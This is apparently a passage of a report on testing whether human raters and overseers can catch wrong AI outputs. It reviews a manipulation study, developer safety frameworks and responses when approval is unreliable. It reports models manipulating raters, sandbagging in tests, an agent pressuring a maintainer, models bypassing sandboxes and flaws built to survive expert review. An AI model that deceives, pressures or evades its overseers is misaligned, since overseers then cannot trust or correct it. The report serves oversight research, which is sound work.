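An audit of ordinary explanations may miss how persuasive a model can be when it tries. In the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, the version of Gemini given only a hidden goal was less likely than one-sided flip cards to strengthen people's existing leanings about health supplements. The model was more persuasive on that topic when the researchers told it to manipulate, so a developer that tested only the first version might have thought it harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also considers sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Rater audits need the same caution, because raters will look reliable if the model argues badly during the audit.

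The people in the audit may also differ from the people who make the decision. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, but a developer may rely on a few expert staff. Experts know more, but they also face more technical arguments, and the teaching experts described earlier missed more than half of the planted errors. The developer therefore has to test its own staff, which limits the size of the audit. If six reviewers judge ten wrong outputs each and approve six of the 60, their measured rate is 10 per cent, but the upper end of the range is nearly 18 per cent, so they fail the test. Simulated people are a poor substitute, because Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in synthetic conversations than in those with real participants.

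An audit also describes a model that the developer may soon replace. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This exemption would be particularly risky for persuasion because later training can change how persuasive a model is, as it did with GPT-4o. A developer should therefore repeat the audit after any further training on human verdicts.

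The developer can also act before the limit is reached. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model crosses a main threshold before the next assessment. If the upper end of the estimated false approval rate rises from 12 per cent in one version to 15 in the next, another rise of that size would take it past the 17 per cent limit, so the developer should already be preparing a replacement for human approval.

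Finally, an audit lasts minutes, while an overseer may work with an agent for months. Suppose the overseer approves 80 per cent of right outputs and 17 per cent of wrong ones, and the agent can revise and resubmit a rejected output until it has had five attempts. If each verdict is independent, the chance that a wrong output eventually gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^5 \approx 0.61$$

Almost every right output gets through as well, so an eventual approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and raises confidence that the output is right from 80 to 87 per cent. Resubmission can be legitimate, since agents do correct real faults, but the audit must then allow as many attempts as the agent gets in practice. Pressure doesn't always succeed. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, an agent pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

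### What developers and the EU have committed to

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. The revised framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions across society. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

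The blogger thezvi rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the old "Critical" threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act. The criticism has some merit for oversight, because a model that persuasive could get a dangerous system past the people who approve releases, and the resulting harm might be a cyberattack, which OpenAI still tracks. The closest remaining category is "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception and colluding with oversight models. OpenAI studies this category but sets no thresholds for it. If a model is highly capable in a tracked area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards hold up against any such behaviour it has discovered.

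OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it assessed the company's new model. In October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model that followed those values would not mislead its raters, but a persuasive model that did not follow them could mislead the raters a developer relies on to check.

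Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. In the April 2026 version of the framework, Google raises the recommended security for such models but still calls the threshold exploratory. Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by hostile people who get hold of a model. That definition does not cover a model persuading a rater inside Google. Google also requires safeguards on a model's use only when it releases the model outside the company.

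The same document has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then reviews the risk periodically, including from sensitive internal uses. This level could cover a model that deliberately deceives its overseer, but it fits poorly for a model that has merely learned from ratings which explanations people accept.

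The EU AI Act has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The evaluation organisation METR wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the code's third draft, that lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the code, uses the same four. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. This definition fits rating work badly, because a rater who approves a faulty booking program usually comes to no harm.

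OpenAI's framework applies its manipulation category to influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. It has graded tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI believes may be better handled by monitoring after release than by testing before it. That may be sensible for election interference, but monitoring after release comes too late to catch manipulation of raters, whose verdicts shape the model before release. The framework's loss-of-control tiers are more relevant. One example in the second tier is a model that can insert subtle flaws that "survive expert review", which amounts to a high false approval rate among experts. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

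The provisions on loss of control and stealth may therefore cover some deliberate deception of overseers. But none of the three sets of commitments limits how often a developer's own raters or overseers may approve wrong outputs. A developer that wants such a limit has to set its own, preferably before the audit and before anyone reads a model's argument for relaxing it.

### What to do when approval fails the test

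Suppose reviewers approve 80 per cent of correct outputs and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the developer starts out 80 per cent confident that an output is correct, an approval raises that confidence to 91 per cent, still short of the required 95. A rejection lowers it to 53 per cent, so the developer can keep treating objections as a reason to stop.

The developer can narrow the task to outputs that reviewers can test. The 30 per cent false approval rate might be an average of 10 per cent on these outputs and 50 per cent on an equal number that reviewers can't test. Approval of a testable output would then have a ratio of 8 and raise confidence to 97 per cent, so the developer could keep using these approvals as evidence. The developer should confirm the lower rate on new outputs, because one group will often have a lower rate than another by chance.

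Limiting what an approval allows can also help, for example by letting an agent run an approved program only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes sandboxes among its safeguards during research. If isolation reduces the harm of a wrong approval from 19 times that of a needless delay to 4 times, the required confidence falls to 80 per cent, which the reviewer already has. But this works only if the sandbox stays isolated, and the Free Press Journal reported that models from leading laboratories had bypassed sandboxes during testing.

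A second option is to change the signal, using the defences described earlier. The new signal needs its own audit, but it doesn't have to meet the standard alone. Suppose a check that doesn't use the model's explanation passes 95 per cent of right outputs and 30 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.2. Multiplying this by a ratio of only 1.6 for human approval gives about 5.1, enough to raise the reviewer's confidence that an output is right from 80 to 95 per cent. This assumes that the two signals' mistakes are independent. Training a model on both signals can undermine that independence, because it favours outputs that both pass the check and convince the reviewer.

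If neither choice works, the developer can wait. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its concerns were cybersecurity and safeguards rather than persuasion, but the pause shows that a leading developer can stop training while it improves its controls. Waiting slows development, and better controls use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. A developer that waits should also decide when it would resume, for example once its reviewers approve no more than 31 of 246 wrong outputs in an audit.

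A developer who keeps accepting work because of approvals that fail the test is in effect trusting the model. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how developers might do this openly, task by task, while people still make decisions such as strategic choices. It favours deferring to systems only slightly more capable than necessary, partly because weaker systems are easier to oversee. It warns that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and says that buying more time for safety work would be much better. Most of its discussion assumes that developers have separately ensured that the systems aren't scheming. Developers can't ensure this by relying on approval from overseers whom the same systems may have persuaded.
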